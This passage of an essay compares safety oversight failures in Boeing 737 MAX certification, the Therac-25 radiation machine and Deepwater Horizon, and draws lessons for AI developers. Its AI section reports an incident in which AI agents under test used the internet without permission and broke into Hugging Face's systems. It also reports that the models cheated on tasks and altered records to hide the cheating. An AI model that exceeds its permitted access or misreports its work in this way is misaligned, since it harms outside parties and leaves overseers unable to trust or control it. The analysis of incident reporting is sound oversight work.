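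The people closest to the work noticed the two faults that mattered most. Each time, another Boeing employee answered their question, and Boeing treated the matter as settled. The representatives could have gone to the FAA, but the system did little to encourage them to and did not require it.

### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut power to the stabilizer.

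The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. In its review of Boeing's redesign, the FAA listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

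The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. This alert might have helped, but a software error had disabled it on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017. A Boeing employee authorized to represent the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers about the error before the Lion Air crash. The alert was not classified as safety-critical, but it was part of the approved design, so no aircraft delivered without a working alert conformed to its type certificate.

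### What the percentages count

The best-known evidence of pressure on Boeing's representatives is a survey the company ran in November 2016, at the height of 737 MAX certification. A whistleblower gave it to the House committee. Among the representatives who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

The report's executive summary does not give the number of responses, so the percentages can't be applied to all 1,500 representatives. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, or less likely because they were afraid. The committee writes in one place that the representatives had experienced undue pressure, and in another that they perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim. Teal and the programme's general manager both knew of the survey and told investigators that they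 did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

The second figure matters even on a cautious reading, because the FAA relied on these people to report problems, including attempts to influence them, and more than a quarter of those who answered were worried about doing so.

The FAA had a similar problem among its own staff. In a survey of its aviation safety employees in 2019 and 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, 71 percent of respondents said that their immediate manager supported safety. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied (1,814 of 7,147).

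Figures for how much Boeing certified are also easy to misread. The committee took its numbers from a timeline by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG, 2020). The FAA had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing in 2013 (32 percent), and 79 of 91 by November 2016 (87 percent). The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the initial share at about 40 percent, but agreed that it grew during the project.

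The often-quoted claim that Boeing "self-certified" 96 percent of its work matches none of these counts, and "self-certified" is the wrong word for delegated work. The 96 percent figure usually refers to Boeing's work in general by 2018, the year after the FAA approved the 737 MAX. According to the inspector general, four American manufacturers together approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft that year.

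All these percentages count every item equally, whether it concerns a trivial part or the flight controls. If the FAA had kept the two safety analyses for itself, it could have delegated 87 percent of the plans and still examined MCAS thoroughly.

### Was delegation to blame?

Some people blamed the crews and the airlines. Their main evidence is the flight before the Lion Air crash, when the pilots survived the same fault. Lion Air also had a poor safety record, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. A Lion Air mechanic supplied photographs as proof of the sensor repair, but Indonesian investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. The captain of the Ethiopian flight had reportedly not trained on his airline's 737 MAX simulator, and his first officer had only 207 hours on 737s.

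These failings may well have contributed, but both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500. The crew that survived had a third person in the cockpit who was free to think about the problem. Boeing's rating depended on two pilots dealing with it in seconds, amid other alarms, without knowing that the system existed. A Boeing test pilot had failed to react that quickly. The rating is wrong if the design is safe only with an unusually good or lucky crew.

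While the FAA was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again, it used a simulator to test how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

A better objection is that the FAA had too few qualified people to supervise the work. The international panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the project (Insurance Journal, 2019) and found that the agency lacked the expertise to understand the automated system (PBS, *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX*, 2019). On this view, delegation would have worked if enough qualified people had been checking it.

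The staffing numbers partly support this, since two technical staff could not follow everything Boeing did on an airliner. But more staff would still not have received the ten-second result, because Boeing did not have to send it. They also might not have prevailed over their own managers. During certification of the Boeing 787, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing its lithium batteries in a steel container. According to a former colleague, managers did not support him and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which concluded that the aircraft did not need one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a container.

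Staffing and delegation are also hard to separate, because FAA engineers learn less about new designs as the agency delegates more. In February 2017, a month before the agency certified the 737 MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned that it was unrealistic to expect a company with a large financial stake to always reach the right finding.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (DOT OIG, 2021), a later audit by the inspector general, found, as the Special Committee had, that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. It also found that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old model. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft first approved in 1967, so the review concentrated on what had changed. This encouraged engineers to treat MCAS as a small addition and neglect its effects on the rest of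 the aircraft and the crew. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Even in 2021, DOT OIG was not convinced that the agency's oversight could identify the next high-risk problem at Boeing's unit.

The double role was one cause among several. Boeing would probably have made the same bad assumption about pilots under any system. But delegation let Boeing employees answer the questions that could have exposed it, and let the FAA believe that someone was asking those questions on its behalf.

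### Who judges the threshold at AI developers

Capability thresholds, like hazard classes, determine how much safety work a developer must do. An AI company therefore has an incentive to prefer a low rating, similar to Boeing's incentive to call MCAS an addition to speed trim. OpenAI did not act on this incentive with Astra.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement, and they need the board's approval only in one narrow case. At OpenAI, the company's leadership makes it, and can reject the advice of its staff panel but answers to a committee of the board. Outsiders cannot tell from Google's framework who the decision-makers report to or who could overrule them.

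Employees who judge an AI developer's models do so on the developer's behalf, so they don't have the double role of Boeing's representatives, who worked for Boeing but acted for the FAA. They still depend on their employer, though, and this dependence extends to more senior people than it did at Boeing. An FAA settlement that took effect in 2016 barred the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit from advocating for the company, whereas the job of Anthropic's chief executive includes advocating for Anthropic.

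Senior people have the authority to stop a release, and when they make the decision, nobody can later claim that it belonged to a different department. But Teal was senior too, and he approved the stronger MCAS without knowing the three facts that should have stopped him, although other people at Boeing knew them. The chief executive of an AI company can likewise act only on the test results that reach the final report, so whoever summarises those results has a good deal of power over the decision.

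It would be fairly easy to find out whether that power is being misused. A developer could ask the staff who evaluate its models the two questions Boeing asked in 2016, whether they feel undue pressure and whether they would be afraid to report it. It could publish the answers with the number of people who replied.

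## Makers who judge reports against their own product: the Therac-25

Boeing's representatives judged the 737 MAX before it went on sale, but makers also judge their products afterwards, when customers report problems. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors, did this badly with its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. Eleven hospitals had one, six in Canada and five in the United States. When hospitals asked about the first four overdoses, AECL answered in three cases that the machine could not have done what they suspected. In the other case it blamed a switch, but could not show that the switch had failed.

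In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They could not get details of how AECL had developed the software or managed its quality control, so their account includes little of the company's side. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official investigation supplied the missing details.

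### The machine

The Therac-25 was a medical linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons to treat tumours. It could aim the electrons directly at tissue near the surface, or fire them at a target to produce X-rays that reach deeper tissue.

In electron mode, the Therac-25 used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, it needed a beam about 100 times stronger, because the cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. The magnets, X-ray target and filter sat on a turntable, which rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. A third position held only a mirror, which operators used to shine ordinary light on the patient and check their aim. The beam was supposed to stay off in this position.

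If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken or spread it before it hit the patient. The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this whatever the computer did. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing code from earlier machines and leaving little documentation.

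Some of the reused code was faulty, but the fault did no harm on the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After the Therac-25 accidents, Borger found that some of these corrections triggered the same software fault, and that the protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on. The Therac-20's good record was therefore weak evidence that the code was safe without those circuits.

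### Two faults in the software

Operators typed each prescription at a terminal outside the treatment room. Most treatments used X-rays, so operators often typed "x" by mistake when the patient needed "e", for electrons. To correct this, they moved the cursor up, changed the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen.

By then the software might already have registered the prescription as complete and begun setting the machine's steering magnets, which took about eight seconds. If the operator made the correction during that time, one part of the program failed to detect it and kept the settings for the strong X-ray beam. Another part, running at the same time, used the corrected prescription and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed the corrected prescription, but the patient received the strong beam without the target or the filter.

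Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. It appeared only when an operator typed quickly, and the operator who encountered it had become fast through practice.

The other fault was in a counter. During setup, the software ran through a loop several hundred times, checking whether the machine was ready. It checked the turntable only if a stored number was not zero, and the program added 1 to that number on every pass. The number had only one byte of memory, which can hold values from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to 0. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that instant, the software skipped the check, and the beam could come on with only the mirror in its path. AECL later repaired the fault by giving the number a fixed value other than zero.

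### Probabilities without grounds

In March 1983, AECL carried out a safety analysis using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it, with a probability for each. AECL left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and assumed that the computer could go wrong only through faulty hardware or random disturbances. Without justifying either number, it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and the probability that it would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million.

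Critics had no way to check AECL's figures, whereas Boeing's rating of MCAS rested on an assumption that a pilot tested in a simulator.

In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) roughly estimate that hospitals gave 100,000 treatments with the machines, assuming 20 machine-years of operation, 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day. Six overdoses in 100,000 treatments is about one in 17,000. The gap between this rate and AECL's figures is enormous, though the comparison is loose because Leveson and Turner do not say whether AECL's figures were per treatment or per hour.

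Schäbe and Braband estimate that Therac-25 machines had perhaps 50,000 hours of use without a known accident before the first overdose, if each treatment counts as an hour. They compare this with a later international standard, which would require six times as many hours without a dangerous failure, 300,000, before a maker could rely on past use to claim even the lowest level of safety. Hospitals still trusted the machine. One operator testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

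Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that in 30 years of investigating software-related accidents and reading reports on them, she always found a probability calculation that had persuaded decision makers the accident could not happen. Such calculations can therefore be convincing even when they are wrong, though her cases don't show how often they are wrong, because she saw only those that ended in accidents.

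### Six overdoses, six answers

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses in the table were estimated afterwards and are uncertain because clinics that simulated the faults got very different results.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
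| July 26, 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Survived with minor disability |
| March 21, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications five months later |
| April 11, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000, as AECL measured it | Died three weeks later |
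| January 17, 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

The overdoses therefore killed three of the six patients, if one includes the man at Yakima who was already dying.

The patient in Marietta felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Later that month the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said no. The patient sued that autumn. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nobody had reported the accident to it before March 1986, though Still had asked "some rather odd questions". Leveson and Turner think some of AECL's managers must have known about it from the lawsuit by November 1985. The FDA apparently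 heard nothing about the accident until after those in Tyler.

In Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds, and the display showed that the patient had received no dose. The operator followed standard practice and pressed "P", for "proceed", repeating this until the machine had stopped five times. The machines stopped often, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

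AECL sent an engineer to Hamilton but could not reproduce the failure. It suspected one of the small switches the computer used to detect the turntable's position, so it changed how the computer read them. AECL told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but wrote to the FDA that it could "only suspect" the cause. An FDA official later thought the cause had probably been the counter fault, which the new switch logic did not fix.

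Regulators knew about Hamilton. The FDA audited AECL's changes and classed them as the kind of recall used when serious harm is unlikely. AECL wrote to four American hospitals asking them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been hurt. In November 1985, Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau went further, asking AECL to make the machine end a treatment after a dose-rate malfunction, so that the operator could not simply press "P" to continue. It also asked for a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. AECL reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three and did not install the device.

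The next patient, in Yakima, developed red stripes on her hip. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL in January 1986, and AECL sent back two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury, adding that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital's physicist later said the staff had believed AECL partly because it had told them the machine was now 100,000 times safer. They recorded the cause as unknown. Leveson and Turner mention no report to a regulator at the time.

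In Tyler that March, an operator changed an "x" to an "e" and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensor. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom did not work.

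Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said AECL staff told him they knew of no overexposures involving the Therac-25. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7.

Four days later the same operator made the same correction and got the same message. This time Hager took the machine out of service himself. He and the operator repeated her steps until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and realised it depended on how fast she typed. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

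AECL reported the accidents to the FDA on April 15, after the Texas health department had done so. It also wrote to hospitals that day, telling them to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the switch. The letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and the FDA objected. On May 2 the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a plan for repairing it.

AECL handled the 1987 accident in Yakima better. It began investigating immediately, turned to the software after a week of checking the hardware, and warned hospitals nine days after the overdose. In February the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and Canada took similar action. AECL and the FDA had spent months exchanging drafts of the repair plan. No one had yet installed the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, which an AECL manager reportedly said would have prevented this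 overdose too.

### Why nobody connected the reports

Each hospital saw one strange injury, except Tyler and Yakima, which each saw two. AECL could compare them. US law at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, and Congress's audit office found that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. So AECL collected the reports about its own machine, decided whether they were connected and chose what to tell everyone else.

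A maker that judges reports against its own product can easily dismiss the early ones. It believes the product is safe, so it treats each report as an isolated event with some other cause. It then tells the next customer that nothing similar has happened before, and the customer stops looking for a fault in the product.

This can happen without anyone lying. AECL's denial in Tyler is hard to reconcile with its own earlier investigation of an overdose in Hamilton, but FDA investigators also found that the company had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents, so some of its staff may not have known what others knew. At a 1986 meeting of Therac-25 users, AECL's representative said the company did not want to spread rumours. That concern had some basis, since a false alarm could have interrupted cancer treatment for many patients.

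Kroll and colleagues attribute the dismissals to overconfidence in the design and to poor risk assessment by operators and regulators. This seems harsh on the operators, who had learned in training that an overdose was nearly impossible and whose screens showed doses that were too low.

The FDA required only a "pre-market notification" for the Therac-25, in which AECL had to establish that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. This was closer to self-certification than Boeing's arrangement, in which company representatives exercised powers delegated by the FAA. The FDA could still reject the claim of equivalence, and could order repairs later. Equivalence was a poor test for this machine because the software that had replaced the interlocks made it more dangerous than its predecessors. Boeing likewise had the 737 MAX certified as a variant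 of an older aircraft.

### Would outsiders have found the faults?

Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the problems and forced AECL to respond. They also quote a Canadian physicist, J.A. Rawlinson, who proposed that an independent panel assess each new type of accelerator before hospitals used it.

Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* that the Therac-25's faults came to light through use and testing, and that code review alone, even by an outsider, might have missed them. They have a stake in the question because they work on software that analyses DNA evidence, and defence lawyers often ask to inspect such code. But AECL's experience supports them. A consultant it later hired to inspect the software could not express high confidence in the parts that controlled beam energy and scanning, so AECL added interlocks that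 did not depend on the computer.

An outsider could make the machine safer without finding either fault. In November 1985 the Canadian bureau, which knew about neither, asked AECL to add an independent check on the turntable and to make the machine end treatment after a malfunction, but it did not yet force AECL to make the changes. The turntable check would probably not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the screen indicated, but it could have prevented the 1987 overdose in Yakima. Ending treatment after a malfunction would have spared the first Tyler patient his second dose.

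### Who hears about misbehaving AI models

AI developers are in much the same position as AECL. Users complain to the company, and its staff and monitoring software raise alerts internally. The company decides whether the reports form a pattern and whom to tell, except where newer laws require it to notify the authorities. Outsiders can collect only what becomes public. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists twelve reports about the Hugging Face break-in, but it would have had none if both companies had kept quiet.

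OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on that break-in records in unusual detail who knew what and when. The agents in the table are AI models that OpenAI was training or testing. The test from late June onwards measured their hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Staff notice agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
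| June 27 | A security alert leads to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| July 5–7 | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised system offline, then resumes testing | OpenAI's responders and the system's supplier |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Nobody at OpenAI yet |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | The public |
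| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own models | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day. Nine months after the first Therac-25 overdose, AECL was still denying that an overdose was possible.

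OpenAI was much slower to recognise that it had a problem. Eight weeks passed between the first observation in the table and the call to Hugging Face. OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says its incident response leaders did not know in early July how significant the messages between agents were, although a team at OpenAI had noticed this kind of activity in May. This resembles AECL's failure to follow up Still's phone call more than its letter to Yakima, because no outsider had accused OpenAI of anything and it had not denied anything.

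Hugging Face was also better equipped than the hospitals, because it runs its own servers and could detect and investigate the intrusion. It had gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Someone harmed by a chatbot's bad advice would be in a weaker position, closer to the first Yakima patient's, with one odd case and no way to learn of others.

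### Companies that publish bad news about themselves

OpenAI's report discloses much that is embarrassing to the company, including that cheating on tasks became more common over the training runs that led to the incident and that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide the cheating. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the 1980s, by contrast, AECL refused to show users its source code and could not name the two outside experts who it said had reviewed the code.

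These cases show that a developer doesn't always protect its product's reputation. But a company that publishes voluntarily also chooses when to publish and how much to disclose. In late July, Hugging Face released a detailed account of the attack, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI had promised a fuller report and delivered it a month later.

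OpenAI also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models had behaved. They published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Those dates cover the attack but not the warning signs in May and June or the decision to let the test continue. The groups found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, not one or two as previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The public has to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it hired to learn how the company handled the earlier warnings.

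OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test "can drop over 100x" when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This claim is better supported than AECL's 100,000-fold improvement, because OpenAI measured the behaviour, whereas AECL calculated the effect of repairing a switch that might have been working. Still, OpenAI designed the measurement after the incident, and "can" suggests that the reduction is not always so large. The staff in Yakima treated AECL's figure as a reason to dismiss a suspicious event, and customers would be unwise to do the same with OpenAI's.

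OpenAI says it is now defining which model behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause a test or isolate a system. This should help staff get an observation like the one in May to someone with authority. The plan also covers telling affected outsiders "where appropriate", which OpenAI will judge for itself.

Others have proposed reporting channels that the developer does not control. Barkett and colleagues want an anonymous, no-fault system modelled on the one aviation workers use to report safety problems. Leveson and Turner pointed to a US Air Force rule that requires companies that build space systems to give users an up-to-date record of safety-related failures, including those on earlier missions and similar systems. They thought governments might require something similar of all manufacturers, since a company would have less reason to hide its failures if its competitors had to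 reveal theirs. With such a record, the staff in Yakima could have read about the Hamilton accident in January 1986, while they were still examining the heating pad.

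## Regulators with an interest in the industry's growth: Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling in the United States, had a financial stake in the rigs it inspected, whereas the FDA had none in the Therac-25. The MMS leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of what they earned there, and enforced the safety rules. After the Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, many people blamed this combination of jobs. If they were right, moving safety decisions from a company to a government is not enough, because the government may want the industry to grow as much as the company does.

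### One agency with three jobs

James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created MMS in 1982. He wanted more domestic drilling, and a commission had reported that the government was missing out on hundreds of millions of dollars in oil revenue. Two other agencies had previously divided the offshore work. MMS both regulated offshore drilling and collected revenue from it, but Honigsberg (2011) points out in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* that Watt kept these functions separate for drilling on land. If he combined them offshore only for efficiency, it is hard to see why he didn't do the same onshore.

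MMS collected more than $210 billion between 1983 and 2010, mostly from oil and gas. By the end of that period it collected about $13 billion a year, and only the tax authorities brought in more for the government. From 1998 onwards, the agency often drew 40 to 50 percent of its discretionary budget from the money it collected, so a fall in drilling could reduce the agency's own budget as well as the Treasury's revenue.

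The safety side was much smaller. Honigsberg counts 60 inspectors for 3,795 production platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, or about 63 platforms each. On the Pacific coast, ten inspectors covered 23 facilities.

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill in May 2010 to find out what had gone wrong. It concluded in January 2011 that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a built-in financial incentive to promote drilling, which was in tension with its duty to make drilling safe. Deepwater wells had brought in more money and more danger, but the agency had not improved its oversight to match.

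### How MMS treated the oil companies

MMS took many of its rules from the industry. By 2010 it had adopted at least 78 industry standards, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017). Two weeks after the blowout, it completed a rule on controlling pressure in deepwater wells, using text from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. BP had sent in a favourable comment on the rule, according to a Washington Post investigation quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure* (2010).

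Borrowing standards from industry can be defended, like delegation in aviation, on the grounds that industry has the expertise. But when a voluntary standard becomes law, the companies that wrote it have also decided how strict the law will be. Bratspies (2011), in *A Regulatory Wake-Up Call*, calls this an implicit privatization and thinks discussions of regulatory capture often overlook it.

In 1991 MMS tried to promote safety management programmes for offshore operators, but industry and sceptical political appointees delayed the effort so often that there was still no final rule when the Deepwater Horizon exploded. MMS also halved how often companies had to test their blowout preventers, the valves that close a well in an emergency, because the industry said the equipment was more reliable than the agency believed. And it exempted BP's Macondo well, which the Deepwater Horizon was drilling,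 from a full environmental impact statement. It granted hundreds of these exemptions in the same year.

In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general described illegally close relationships between oil company employees and staff in MMS's Royalty in Kind programme, which took the government's share in oil instead of cash. Some MMS staff accepted gifts from companies. Danielle Brian, who led a watchdog group, complained in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* that officials moved too freely between MMS and the industry. The agency's last director under President George W. Bush went on to run an offshore industry association.

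### The blowout, and what MMS had reviewed

BP operated the Macondo well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement. The well lay under 5,000 feet of water and extended another 13,000 feet below the seabed. By April 20, 2010, the crew had finished drilling and was preparing to seal the well so that another rig could later produce oil from it.

During drilling, a column of heavy fluid called mud keeps oil and gas from rising. Before leaving, the crew had to replace some of the mud with seawater, which is lighter. After that, the cement at the bottom of the well would have to hold the oil and gas back. To check the cement, the crew ran a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether anything flowed in. The readings indicated that the cement had failed, but the people in charge on the rig decided the well had passed.

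They went on removing mud. Oil and gas rose through the well, and the gas exploded on the rig, killing eleven workers. The blowout preventer did not seal the well, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days.

Fred Bartlit, the Commission's chief counsel, and his team compared BP's decisions with the rules and with what MMS staff had checked. The table draws on their *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011).

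| Issue at Macondo | Rule at the time | What MMS did |
|---|---|---|
| Cement mixture | No duty to test it or report the results | Did not review it |
| Negative pressure test | None | Knew that BP planned one, but not how BP would judge it |
| Depth of the upper cement plug | Top no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed | Let BP place it 3,000 feet below |
| Removing mud with only one barrier in the well | None | Did not consider it |
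| Blowout preventer, test pressure | Set by regulation | Allowed lower pressures, in line with industry practice |
| Blowout preventer, major inspection | Every three to five years | Inspected the rig on April 1 and missed that the inspection was years overdue |

BP's last request to MMS was to approve the upper plug. Because BP wanted to set it so deep, and in seawater, the crew had to remove more mud before the plug was in place. BP gave its reasons in 40 words, and MMS agreed in less than 90 minutes. The official who approved the request had spoken to BP, which wanted room for a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the top of the well's inner pipe in place. He admitted that he had no training or expertise in lockdown sleeve procedures. The rules let him allow a departure only if it was at least as safe as the normal method.

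One drilling engineer in MMS's New Orleans office reviewed several hundred permit applications a year. The agency approved three applications for the well's final section of pipe in which BP had made obvious mistakes. All three gave the volume of cement as 26 barrels, although BP planned to pump 60 and needed far more than 26 to meet the agency's rule. The mistakes did no harm, but their approval suggests that nobody was checking the figures carefully.

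### Conflict of interest, capture and incapacity

A staff paper for the Commission, described in Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010), criticized MMS for three different problems: a cozy relationship with the industry, a lack of technical sophistication and a shortage of resources.

An agency has a conflict of interest when doing one of its jobs well makes another harder. MMS had this conflict from the day Watt gave it both jobs, and would have had it even if every employee had put safety first.

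Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define regulatory capture as a condition in which regulation benefits the regulated companies instead of the public, according to *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), Christopher Carrigan's chapter on MMS.

An agency suffers from incapacity when it lacks the staff, knowledge or legal power to do its job, however much it wants to.

The gifts are evidence of capture, although people often cite them as proof that MMS put revenue ahead of safety. The Royalty in Kind staff were supposed to get money out of the oil companies, and a royalty collector who is too friendly with them is likely to cost the Treasury money. If anything, the gifts count against the idea that MMS cared too much about revenue.

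Leniency towards an industry does not prove capture either. Less than two years after the blowout, members of Congress were pressing the new offshore safety bureau to issue drilling permits faster, citing petrol prices and rigs leaving for Brazil, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). A regulator that speeds up permits because elected politicians want cheaper fuel may be making a bad decision, but it is not necessarily working for the oil companies.

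The remedies differ too. A government can deal with a conflict of interest by giving the conflicting jobs to separate agencies. The Obama administration did this after the blowout, and the Trump administration now wants to undo it, according to *'Exceedingly reckless': Deepwater Horizon vets slam Trump offshore overhaul* (Stevenson, 2026). But the official in New Orleans would still not have understood lockdown sleeves if the jobs had been separated. To fix that, MMS needed better training, or salaries high enough to attract people who already understood them.

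### How much of the accident the conflict explains

Honigsberg makes the strongest claim that the conflict of interest caused the disaster, writing that Watt's decision led directly to it and that only its date was uncertain. Bob Graham, a co-chairman of the Commission, also blamed the agency's double role, which he said had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety" (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

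Governments had acted on this conflict of interest before Deepwater Horizon. The Chemical Safety Board notes that Congress moved mine safety out of the Interior Department in 1977, after finding that it conflicted with the department's goal of maximum production. Britain took offshore safety away from its energy department after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988.

But the Commission traced the immediate causes of the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. Bartlit's team found no evidence that ethical lapses at MMS had played any part, and thought more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the accident. MMS did not always give way to BP. In March 2010, it refused to let the company postpone a test of the blowout preventer.

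BP also had reason to hurry, because it had spent more than $142 million on a well it had planned to drill for $96 million and was at least 38 days behind schedule. Most of the staff involved denied feeling extra pressure. Bartlit's team still thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns had affected their decisions, consciously or not, because so many of those decisions saved time and money while adding risk.

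The official who approved the deep plug did not know enough to question what BP told him. That explains the approval better than royalties do, since nothing in this record suggests that anyone at MMS thought about them when approving it. Some MMS staff recognised risks in the well's design but kept quiet because they saw their job as checking compliance with specific rules. One feared being blamed if he recommended a design and it went wrong.

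The conflict of interest probably explains more about the missing rules. If MMS had required companies to submit written criteria for the negative pressure test, as it did after the accident, the crew would have had something to compare the readings with. The agency had decades to write that rule, but it had an incentive to keep drilling moving, faced an industry that resisted regulation, and had too few people who understood deepwater wells. One accident is not enough to determine which of these mattered most.

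Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. According to Weaver, the Commission thought different systems of regulation were the most likely reason. But those systems differed in many ways besides who collected the royalties, and a death rate for all offshore work is a poor measure of blowout risk.

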